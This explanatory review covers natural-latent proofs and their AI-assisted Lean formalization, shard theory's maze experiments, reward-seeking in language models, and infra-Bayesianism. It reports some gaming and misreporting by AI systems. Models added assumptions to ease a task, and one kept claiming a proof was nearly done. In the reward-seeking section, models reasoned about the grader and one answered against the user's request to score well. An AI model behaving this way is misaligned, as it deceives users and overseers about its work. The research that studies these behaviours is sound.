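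With small errors the remedy is less obvious. With Carol's coin, for instance, there is no sharp line between the digits of the bias that 1,000 flips settle and the ones that are nearly pure noise. The conjecture is that some deterministic function $f$ of the observations always does almost as well as the best latent with randomness in it. That is, for some constant $C$ that works for every distribution,

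$$I(X;Y\mid f)+H(f\mid X)+H(f\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\,\big].$$

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They asked for a bound on the largest of the three errors rather than on their sum, which changes $C$ by at most a factor of three. The bound could include a factor of 2 or 3, but it had to hold for errors of every size.

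Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because stochastic latents had made their own paper awkward. In the March 2025 version, they could guarantee only that Alice's latent was a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that it gave no information about the observations beyond what Bob's latent already gave. With deterministic latents, Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

### A factor of nine

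Nobody claimed the money, and on 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had solved the problem themselves after working on it for most of four months.

In their proof, they first discard the value of $\Lambda$ and draw a new one, $\Lambda'$, using only $Y$. Once $Y$ is known, $X$ gives no further information about $\Lambda'$, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. From the latents that are at least as good as $\Lambda'$, they then pick one that can't be improved on any condition without making another worse. If two values of this latent can occur with the same value of $Y$, they give identical predictions about $X$. Merging them therefore makes none of the conditions worse, and once all such values are merged, the latent is deterministic.

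The second half doesn't work without the first. One of the authors explained in a reply to a reader that latents which are merely optimal often lack this property. They had discovered it while assuming that resampling was harmless, which they wrongly believed they had already proved.

A separate post, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), was supposed to justify the resampling. Its lemma stated that if both redundancy errors of $\Lambda$ are at most $\epsilon$, the remaining redundancy error of $\Lambda'$ is at most $9\epsilon$. The argument had three steps:

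1. Replace $\Lambda$ with a latent that equals $\Lambda$ with some tiny probability $z$ and is otherwise a constant. This multiplies every error by $z$, so it is enough to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.
2. For small errors, replace the KL divergence with the first terms of a series. What remains is twice the sum of $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$ over all outcomes, which is an ordinary squared distance.
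3. The route from one end to the other now has three legs, each with a length of at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in suitable units. The whole route is at most $3\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and squaring that gives $9\epsilon$.

Readers of the August post were pleased, and three who responded did not question the lemma. One, who had worried that the programme was stuck, called the result a real step forward. Another, who had read only the recap, wrote a friendly explanation using foggy mirrors and goose pimples. The third tried hard to find a shortcut around the second half of the proof.

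### Twenty hours of reading

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves in a project with the research group Dovetail, to get practice with the proofs. The solution appeared just before they began, so they decided to work through it and improve the factor. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, spent several more days making sure of it, and reported it in mid-October 2025.

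The flaw is in step 2. For each outcome, let $u=\sqrt{Q/P}-1$, the relative gap between the square roots of the two probabilities. The KL divergence is then

$$-2\sum P\ln(1+u),\qquad \ln(1+u)=u-\frac{u^2}{2}+\frac{u^3}{3}-\dots$$

Wentworth and Lorell kept the first two terms of the series and dropped the rest. That is safe if $u$ is close to zero. But step 1 makes the errors small by multiplying most of the probabilities in both $P$ and $Q$ by the same $z$. This factor cancels in $Q/P$, so shrinking $z$ does not change $u$.

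For example, suppose one outcome has probability $4z$ under $P$ and $z$ under $Q$, and a second outcome takes up the rest. For tiny $z$, the true divergence is about $2.55z$ and the approximation gives $2z$. Both approach zero as $z$ shrinks, but the true value stays about 27% larger. If the probabilities are $100z$ and $z$, the true value is more than twice the approximation, and this ratio grows without limit as the probability under $P$ becomes a larger multiple of the probability under $Q$.

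The researchers who wrote the lemma first replied that the problem might not be fatal, because the whole expansion is multiplied by $P$ and so the dropped term vanishes. It does, but the terms they had kept vanish equally fast. After going through the counterexample in detail, they agreed that the approximation needs $Q/P$ to be close to 1 and that their construction doesn't provide this.

Gillen and Harwood's counterexample had a ratio above 10, but the lemma allowed at most 9. With Lorell's help, they then found distributions for which the ratio goes to infinity, so no constant would make the lemma true.

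The counterexamples involve outcomes with very small probabilities. In one, some probabilities were around $10^{-90}$, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $1-10^{-90}$ to 1. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. One of the two checkers spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. The checkers switched to SymPy, which can do exact arithmetic, but it occasionally lost precision without warning, so they moved to Mathematica.

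A few updates later, the authors estimated an over 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw "for a pretty big chunk of our theory." They had published the lemma with a plot of numerical results that seemed to support it. The worst ratio in the plot was about 8, but their optimizer had missed the extreme cases. When it did find something odd, they trusted the proof over the computer.

### A different measure of error, and a ratio near 1.8

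On 31 October, Lorell published a partial repair in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). It measures errors by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the number of bits that one random draw reveals about which of two distributions it came from. The square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the argument about legs of a route works without any series. After resampling, no error is more than five times the sum of the original three.

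But the rest of the theory uses KL divergence, and Lorell wasn't sure that those parts should change. One reader defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse predictions are under the wrong model, and the theory is about which models minds will prefer. Another suggested that it had failed because it weighs each outcome by its probability under the original distribution, so an outcome that was rare before resampling and common afterwards hardly counts in the assumption but counts heavily in the conclusion.

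The conjecture could still be true without the lemma. Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove or refute it, and in a January 2026 post they reported strong numerical evidence for it. The simplest case they studied has two bits, $X$ and $Y$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose $Y$ differs from $X$ with probability 0.1. A constant latent, which ignores both bits, is perfectly redundant but leaves all the correlation unexplained. A latent that copies $X$ explains all the correlation, but $Y$ doesn't quite determine the latent. The best latent is partly random. When the bits agree, it nearly always takes their common value, and when they disagree, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

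| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of $X$ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Best with randomness | 0.065 | 0.204 | 0.269 |

No other deterministic latent beats the copy here, so allowing randomness reduces the error by a factor of about 1.75. The factor peaks at 1.82 when the bits differ about 11% of the time. Long automated searches over variables with three values found no factor above about 1.79, except in a few cases where the search had failed.

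The constant and copy latents are always available, so some deterministic latent always has a total error no larger than the smallest of $I(X;Y)$, $H(X\mid Y)$ and $H(Y\mid X)$. Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent could be much better than that. A commenter pointed out that strings with some shared and some private bits are a counterexample. For the eight-bit strings, the smallest of the three quantities is 3 bits, but the three shared bits are a natural latent with zero error. A second approach, which treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones, gave an inequality in the wrong direction. Gillen and Harwood ended without a promising lead and guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

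### 1,771

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof, written in Lean with the help of language models, that the conjecture holds for all distributions over finite variables. Lorell had spent about a month trying ways to have the models state and prove things in Lean. AI systems had become good at this kind of work. Lean's website hosts a leaderboard of hard formalization problems, on which the top system, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover, has solved 264.

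The proof gives $C=1771$, which is far too large to be useful for most examples. For Carol's coin, the errors of the bias add up to about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,771 bits. A constant latent, which ignores the flips, has an error of only about 3.9 bits. The factor of 2 or 3 that the bounty asked for would give a bound below that. The theorem still establishes the qualitative claim that the deterministic error goes to zero as the stochastic error does.

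Readers worked on it with their own models. One used Anthropic's Fable to lower the constant to 698, and a later contribution lowered it to 96. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true value was about 1.838, but a reader raised the lower bound to 1.948, so the best possible $C$ is between 1.948 and 96. The numerical searches had correctly indicated that the conjecture was true, but they underestimated the constant because some distribution is worse than any they had found. Another extension, proved mainly by OpenAI's GPT 5.6, covers any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

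One participant wanted a stronger theorem that would hold the mediation error fixed and bound only the redundancy errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found that this stronger claim is false, and the two-bit example shows why. A latent that copies $X$ at random 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, slightly below the constant latent's 0.531, and a redundancy error of only 0.005. A deterministic latent can't randomize this way. To get below 0.531 it has to depend on the bits, and then its redundancy error is at least 0.469, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the copies become rarer. So the proved theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but a deterministic latent may have to trade one kind for another.

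### What Lean can't check

Lean would have rejected the 2025 lemma, because you can't drop the end of a series in Lean without proving that the rest is a good enough approximation. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant. One commenter had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their task easier. The extension to many observations also proved a different theorem from the intended one. Lean had verified the proof correctly, but after posting it the author noticed that it covered latents that can be worked out from all the observations but one, which is a weaker condition than being recoverable from any single observation. The author has since added the intended theorem.

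There is unusually good evidence that the main theorem is stated correctly. Before Lorell's announcement, a reader had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. With a little connecting code, Lorell's files proved that version too. The reader also ran the result through a stricter checking tool meant to catch attempts to fool Lean. Both people could in principle have made the same mistake, but the definitions are short and several others read them.

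Another reader's attempt, which never reached a Lean check, shows why the check was valuable. The reader spent about two weeks pressing Fable to prove the conjecture, and Fable reported a proof with a large constant. When the reader asked it to formalize the argument, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times and kept reporting that it was nearly done. After another week the reader gave up, unable to tell how much of the proof was real.

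Hardly anyone seems to understand the proof that did work. Lorell published no prose version, joking that the proof was unfit for company, and admitted to not having studied its details carefully. When asked why such a simple statement needed such an ugly proof, Lorell had no idea. One reader promised to study the proof for as long as it takes, but only after someone reduces the constant to a small number. That condition is sensible if, as another comment argued, a proof with a nearly optimal constant would have to use the real reason the theorem is true, while a proof with a looser constant would not have to.

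Gillen and Harwood's check invalidated a theorem, but it also showed exactly which step of the proof fails and for what kind of distribution.

### Did the September paper depend on the broken step?

Wentworth and Lorell finished their paper on 5 September 2025, after the false proof and before anyone had found the flaw. The paper's theorems don't depend on that proof. Its definition of redundancy requires each observation to determine the latent from the start, and the proofs in the appendix use a handful of general rules for combining approximate independence conditions, without resampling.

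The case for studying only deterministic latents did depend on the broken step. In the forum version, Wentworth and Lorell said they could now write the paper the way they wanted "without sacrificing generality". They later added a note to that version saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. For ten months, then, the paper's theorems were sound but might have left out important cases. The Lean proof largely removes that worry for pairs of finite variables whose stochastic errors are very small. For errors like those of Carol's coin, the known constants are still too large for the proof to help.

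The result's importance for alignment is less clear. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. They also saw a practical use for it. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The theorem suggested then calculating the deterministic constraint the three share. A proof that such a constraint exists doesn't provide a way to find it, and Lorell still wants a constructive proof.

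By the end of that year, Wentworth reported in an update on the research plan that their main focus had moved away from natural latents. One contributor to the 2026 discussion, who had used a great many tokens on the problem, considered it a fun challenge but not particularly important for the natural abstraction programme compared with much of the remaining work.

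## What has shard theory predicted, and what did the tests show?

Shard theory is an account of how training gives an agent its values. It contains no proofs, so readers have to judge it by what trained agents do rather than check it the way Gillen and Harwood checked the resampling lemma.

### From reward to bids

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts it according to a numerical reward. In the simplest version, each adjustment is

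$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in that situation and in others that the network processes similarly. The reward only scales the adjustment, and the network does not need to receive it as an input. Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people should therefore stop thinking of reward as the agent's goal. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

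Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar sets off an innate reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations came just before, such as "grab the juice in front of me". Later the baby happens to turn round, finds juice behind it and drinks. This strengthens turning round in situations where the baby knows there is juice behind it. After many such events the baby has a shard, which is a cluster of juice-related influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts.

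The baby also develops a crude ability to plan. Most shards don't plan. The juice shard just pushes the planner in ways that led to juice in the past, which Pope and Turner call bidding. Other shards, such as one for playing with friendly adults, bid for other plans. Training gradually stops the baby from dithering between plans, because a baby who keeps turning back and forth gets neither juice nor play.

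### Which claims rule anything out

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan split shard theory into nine theses. Some of them rule out many more possible observations than others.

| Thesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | Nothing definite, because no agreed procedure picks out an agent's shards |
| Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, not raw sensations | Agents that mostly value sensations |
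| Shards bid for plans | Very little, because the thesis leaves open how bids work, what each one weighs and how they combine |
| Reward is a poor description of what an agent ends up pursuing | Trained agents that pursue reward itself |
| Shards that plan strategically end up in control | Highly capable agents that stay divided, though the thesis sets no deadline |
| Values depend heavily on the path training takes and little on the network's design | Different designs that learn different values from the same training |
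| Designers can reliably shape values through the choice of rewards | Values that vary unpredictably between near-identical training runs |
| Alignment researchers need not treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem | No single observation, since this is advice about how to divide up the work |
| Human values form in this way | Evidence that people inherit specific values |

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions differ from those in training.

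Chan already had some evidence against two of the theses. Small networks can learn to add numbers on a clock face by turning them into waves. One type of network used three to five wave frequencies, while another of similar size used up to 50. Even within one type, a different random starting point led to different frequencies. Frequencies aren't values, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that design and chance both affect what a network learns.

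*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, from the same winter, splits the theory differently. It finds that several of the main claims don't involve shards at all, such as the claim that people learn most of their values during their lives. It also finds that the central claim about shards is close to a definition of a shard as a set of computations that helped to obtain reward in the past. This definition implies that rewarded actions become more likely, but that only describes what the training algorithm does. Training can also strengthen a useless action that happened to come just before a reward. By definition such an action belongs to no shard, so an agent can learn habits that the theory doesn't cover.

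The same post describes a more specific version. Shards are inactive most of the time, and each active shard adds its own contribution to the log-probability of the actions it favours. This is the formula for competing values from the first section of this comparison, and it rules out almost nothing until someone names the shards and their triggers in advance. Turner's team came closest to doing so with a mouse in a maze.

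### The network and the forecasts

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network earlier, for a study of goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million parameters, and its input is a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze from above. A mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. In the 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

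Turner's team hadn't trained the network, so they could not have shaped it to fit their theory. But they did choose it, because the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went towards the corner. The mazes useful for telling these two behaviors apart have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

Each team member wrote down forecasts while working. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing any results, Turner invited outsiders to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One question was whether the network had a single goal it planned towards. The four people who gave a number said 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. For "several contextually activated goals", three of them said 15%, 20% and 60%, and the fourth wrote "depends on your definition".

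Several outsiders correctly predicted in rough terms that the mouse would head for the top right but turn off for cheese that was close enough. One gave a 90% probability that, with other factors held fixed, the cheese would attract the mouse more the nearer it was to the top-right square. The broad pattern was not hard to foresee, so getting it right is only modest evidence for shard theory.

Turner also made a specific prediction. According to the team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that collected reward efficiently would respond only to the number of steps. But training had rewarded moves towards cheese that was visibly close, so a cheese shard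 might respond to how close the cheese looks, even with a wall in the way.

The team also got some things wrong. They expected the mouse to choose cheese more often when the decision square was near the corner. Their first analysis showed the opposite, and in a later one they dismissed that factor as a statistical artifact. They had also expected the mouse to have two goals, cheese and the corner, but in some mazes it goes to neither. For a while they treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

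### Where the mouse went

The full results are in Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 had a decision square and cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using three distances.

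| Distances used in the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to top-right corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Predictions that use all three distances make about 38% fewer mistakes than always guessing the same outcome. The mouse's choice clearly depends on the situation. The distance from the cheese to the corner is by far the most useful, which fits the idea that the cheese shard is more active in places that resemble training.

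Turner's specific prediction did less well. Straight-line distance has an effect in the predicted direction, but leaving it out lowers predictive accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The team repeated the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese block. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when it was more steps away or farther from the corner. Straight-line distance had the predicted effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Each of these analyses used only about 550 mazes, and the method sets weak effects to zero, so some inconsistency is unsurprising. Still, the effect of straight-line distance is the weakest of the three, and it is the one that best distinguishes shard theory's predictions from the behavior of an efficient reward collector.

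### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. In eleven of these channels, the positive values visibly follow the cheese around the maze. To test whether the eleven carry anything else, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

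The team then picked a spot in the maze and set a single activation there, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for spots near the usual route to the top right. The team measured success as the average probability of a correct step along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These averages are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1% of the time, though it can wander and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the spot worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

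Another method was to run the network on the same maze with and without cheese and record the difference in activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" during a run made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at that location, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. This is supported by the fact that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector makes the mouse behave differently from how it does when there is no cheese.

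This became the most influential part of the project. In January 2023 Turner gave a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change the values of a language model. He lowered this to 35% in early March and raised it to 65% a few days later, just before publication. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model whose internals it had altered to make it keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner returned to the forum post to claim credit for the forecast. He has also said that he would not have tried the maze project without shard theory, but someone who rejects the theory can use the technique equally well.

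### How much this favours shards over the alternatives

Turner concluded that the maze results falsify "extremely confident versions" of the view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximize training reward. He pointed out that "go to the corner block" isn't such a goal, because the cheese could be on any of the block's 25 squares. Yet the mouse sometimes passes within three squares of the cheese and carries on to the corner. One commenter asked whether anybody held the view he was refuting, arguing that it implies networks would memorize their training data, which nobody predicts.

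A more serious rival explanation is that the mouse has one fixed set of preferences, under which it values both the cheese and the corner but discounts whatever takes longer to reach. Such a mouse would also choose differently in different mazes. Only the straight-line effect is direct evidence against this explanation, and the team accepted that some cleverly constructed single objective might still predict the mouse's behaviour well.

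The edits to the network don't settle this. A reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation has to be made of parts that don't look like motivation, and that changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to redirect the drive to reach it. That is a reasonable account of motivation, but a mouse that wanted only cheese would also walk to the wrong place if someone changed its record of the cheese's location.

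Another critic complained that shard theory mostly restates machine learning researchers' existing assumption that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner sees a difference. He expects the rules to interlock and gradually build up intelligence, while others imagine an assortment of shallow statistical tricks. The maze experiment can't show which view is right. The network has no memory, and the team reported no planner inside it, so the experiment did not test whether shards bid for plans.

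The most useful disagreement was over whether better training would produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. A commenter predicted that it would, and offered even odds that a network trained with DreamerV3, a method that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. A team member replied that this would be somewhat surprising, since even a network trained with cheese across a 15×15 block sometimes went to the corner. The two sides agreed on what would count as being wrong without having to define a shard.

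The maze results are good evidence that training can produce an agent whose goals depend on context, but weak evidence for shard theory's account of how those goals form. They neither support nor undermine most of the nine theses.

### Can an undefined shard be wrong?

One commenter told Turner that his informal writing made it hard to tell whether he was right, since words like "motivations" could mean many things. For instance, nothing in it seemed to the commenter to rule out shards being small agents with their own goals. The commenter wanted definitions, even simplified ones, and thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory came from an outsider.

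Turner replied that although the hypothesis was informal, its predictions were precise enough to grade. He had predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue cheese and sometimes go to the corner, and anyone could check whether it did. But Turner, whose earlier power-seeking theorems were fully formal, agreed that the theory as a whole needed more precision. He said he had proposed the maze project for this reason, and that it had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a follow-up study of a maze-solving network, still described that definition as an open question.

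Turner is right that a vague idea can lead to a clear forecast, but the vagueness becomes a problem when the forecast fails. For example, when the effect of the corner's distance had the opposite sign from the one predicted, no part of shard theory had to change. A reader of Turner's questionnaire suggested that the team also write down what they would expect if a given assumption were false, because otherwise they could explain away a mistake and keep their favorite assumptions.

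In a related criticism, one critic argued that plans to align an AI by choosing which shards it develops rely on steps nobody knows how to carry out. If the training environments are too simple, the AI will learn rules that have nothing to do with people. If they become complicated too quickly, training may fail or teach something unintended. The critic called such steps "magic". Turner disliked the word and proposed "many free parameters" instead. He had listed many of the same open problems himself, but added that the approach might still work if values form so robustly that most choices turn out fine. The critic answered that any process is robust only to some range of mistakes, and that designers who understand the problem poorly will make worse ones.

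The free parameters matter for explanation as well as design, because they let someone describe almost any behaviour in terms of shards after seeing it. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Turner has since said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. He has also explained that he got stuck and burned out before he could write up more than the introductory material, felt he was failing to convey his intuitions, and decided to look for empirical results instead.

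### Inherited values and unified ones

Pope and Turner's account of people is easier to contradict. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and that genes supply little beyond crude reward circuitry. A professor of evolutionary psychology objected in October 2022 that this conflicts with behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a given population that is associated with genetic differences. It averages 49% across 17,804 traits in twin studies and is about 40% for political values. Growing up in the same family usually makes little difference. The professor also argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, their influence should fade with age, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

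These figures don't clearly refute shard theory, though they are a problem for anyone who thinks upbringing explains most differences in values. Heritability measures how much genes matter without showing how they act. If one child inherited a reward circuit that responds strongly to sugar and another inherited one that responds strongly to company, they would learn different values from similar experiences. Those values would be heritable even though the children learned them from scratch. Small differences like these could also grow with age, as each child seeks out more of what it finds rewarding. The professor didn't think the objection was fatal either, and expected that a revised version of the theory could take account of the evidence.

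To make this a real test, shard theorists would have to say how much variation in values the reward circuits can explain, and which values should show little heritability. Otherwise the theory is equally compatible with a heritability of 0.1 or 0.7.

In a March 2026 discussion of models that reason step by step before answering, one critic accepted that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but thought it would mislead people about smarter ones. The critic argued that a system that reflects on its conflicting drives may settle on a single goal or a compromise, and from then on behave like a maximizer. An earlier critic thought shard theorists were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents develop out of collections of shards.

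Turner once wrote about this in some detail and agreed that there was a substantial gap. In his account, shards may eventually become aware of one another and bargain, after which the agent acts on one coherent set of preferences. Chan's fifth thesis is similar. So the theory already includes the critics' prediction. But if it fits both divided and unified agents, only a claim about when the change happens could be shown to be wrong, and the published versions don't make one.

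### Do language models pursue reward?

Turner's claim about reward rules out more possible results than most of the others, and much more evidence now bears on it. Chan's main objection in 2022 was that a narrowly trained agent can pursue anything that happens to accompany reward, such as a corner of a maze. When training covers a wider range of tasks, fewer of these substitutes accompany reward in every task, so training increasingly favours agents that aim at reward directly.

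Recent models do show signs of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what would score well with the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They did so without any special prompting. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

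Turner defended his position in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, restating it as a claim about motives: agents will not come to value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He argued that even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may have another motive, so reading its reasoning can't settle what motivates it. For instance, in the odd-number case, the model may have treated the data block as a better guide to the task than the user's request. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes early signs of motives resembling reward-seeking, but says that several similar motives are at least about as plausible.

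A reply under *When is reward ever the optimization target* also raises a theoretical objection. It considers an agent in an environment where the rewarding choice can switch without warning. Simple reinforcement learning might teach the agent to try something else after five failures. Although this looks like a habit, the network may have learned to do it by estimating the chance that a switch has happened and choosing the option with the highest expected reward. In that case, a training algorithm with no concept of a goal has produced an agent that optimizes reward. Turner's point about the update rule is correct, but it doesn't settle what kind of agent the rule will produce.

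The Apollo and OpenAI researchers try to resolve the ambiguity by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train copies of the model on articles, papers and textbooks written as though some fact about the grader were true, so that the copies hold contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards. They don't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because that is unreliable, as the model may suspect a trick. If behaviour changes with the belief, the model is reward-seeking by their definition.

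This is a much sharper test than anything available in 2022, and a strong effect would contradict the idea that models only carry out habits that reward once reinforced. It would not contradict Turner's restated claim, because the definition also covers models that please the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The 2022 essay disagreed more broadly with people who expected very capable agents to be reward optimizers. The words "intrinsically and primarily" make the restated claim compatible with much of the new evidence, but they also mean that it rules out less. Testing it would require finding cases where the grader's approval no longer serves any other aim the model might have, and checking whether the model still pursues that approval.

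## What do the most mathematical frameworks prove, and about which systems?

Shard theory produced forecasts but no theorems. Infra-Bayesianism, the power-seeking theorems and a proposal called QACI instead began with exact definitions, well before there was any system to test them on. Critics have mostly questioned whether the systems people build will fit those definitions, rather than the mathematics itself.

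### A world too big to be a hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees assume realizability, which means that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true.

Without that assumption, a learner can become very confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose its only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, but the coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 10,000 flips, one side is typically ahead by about 80, so the learner favours one hypothesis by odds of about $9^{80}$ to 1.

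Adding a fair coin to the list would fix this case. But a learner in the real world can't list every possibility, because the world contains the learner itself and other agents at least as complicated. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Vanessa Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel (under his forum name, Diffractor), proposes hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" leaves the remaining bits open. Each hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with the stated property. A learner may be able to find out that the property holds even though it could never describe the whole sequence.

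To make decisions with such a hypothesis, the agent values each option by its worst case. If $\Psi$ is a closed convex set of distributions (one that contains its boundary and every mixture of its members) and $f$ is the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

and the agent picks the option for which this number is largest.

Suppose the chance of drawing a red ball lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and each bet pays 1 if it wins. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth 0.3 and a bet against red is worth $1-0.6=0.4$. A sure payment of 0.45 beats both. A Bayesian would never take the 0.45, because whatever single probability they assign to red, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5.

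However, someone who can place half a bet each way gets 0.5 for certain, which beats 0.45. Tossing a private coin to decide which bet to place is just as good on average if the chance of red is already fixed. The theory's more recent papers allow a different distribution for each action. The chance of red can then be 0.3 if the agent bets on red and 0.6 if it bets against, so tossing a coin gives no protection.

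An infra-Bayesian agent can hold many hypotheses of this kind, with ordinary probabilities over them, and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. For example, an agent with good evidence that strokes are rare doesn't plan as though one were likely.

### Why sets of distributions aren't enough

Statisticians had worked with sets of probability distributions for decades before 2020. Kosoy and Appel mainly added a way to update them on new evidence without contradicting earlier plans. Their introduction uses a fair coin to show the difficulty. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has no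 basis for assigning probabilities to the two environments.

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the flip, the better plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, an agent that drops the tails branch sees that each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers now look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

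The solution attaches to each distribution the reward it would have earned in the branches that didn't happen. COPY gets 0.5 from the tails branch and REVERSE HEADS gets 0.25. With these rewards included, saying "heads" is worth 1 or 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75, so the agent still prefers "tails". When every set contains just one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

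### One regret bound and its conditions

A regret bound is a proved limit on how much worse a learner does than the best policy in some class. The strongest published ones for infra-Bayesian learners come from Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They compare the learner with what the best action would guarantee. If $M$ is a hypothesis and $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under it, the regret over $T$ rounds is

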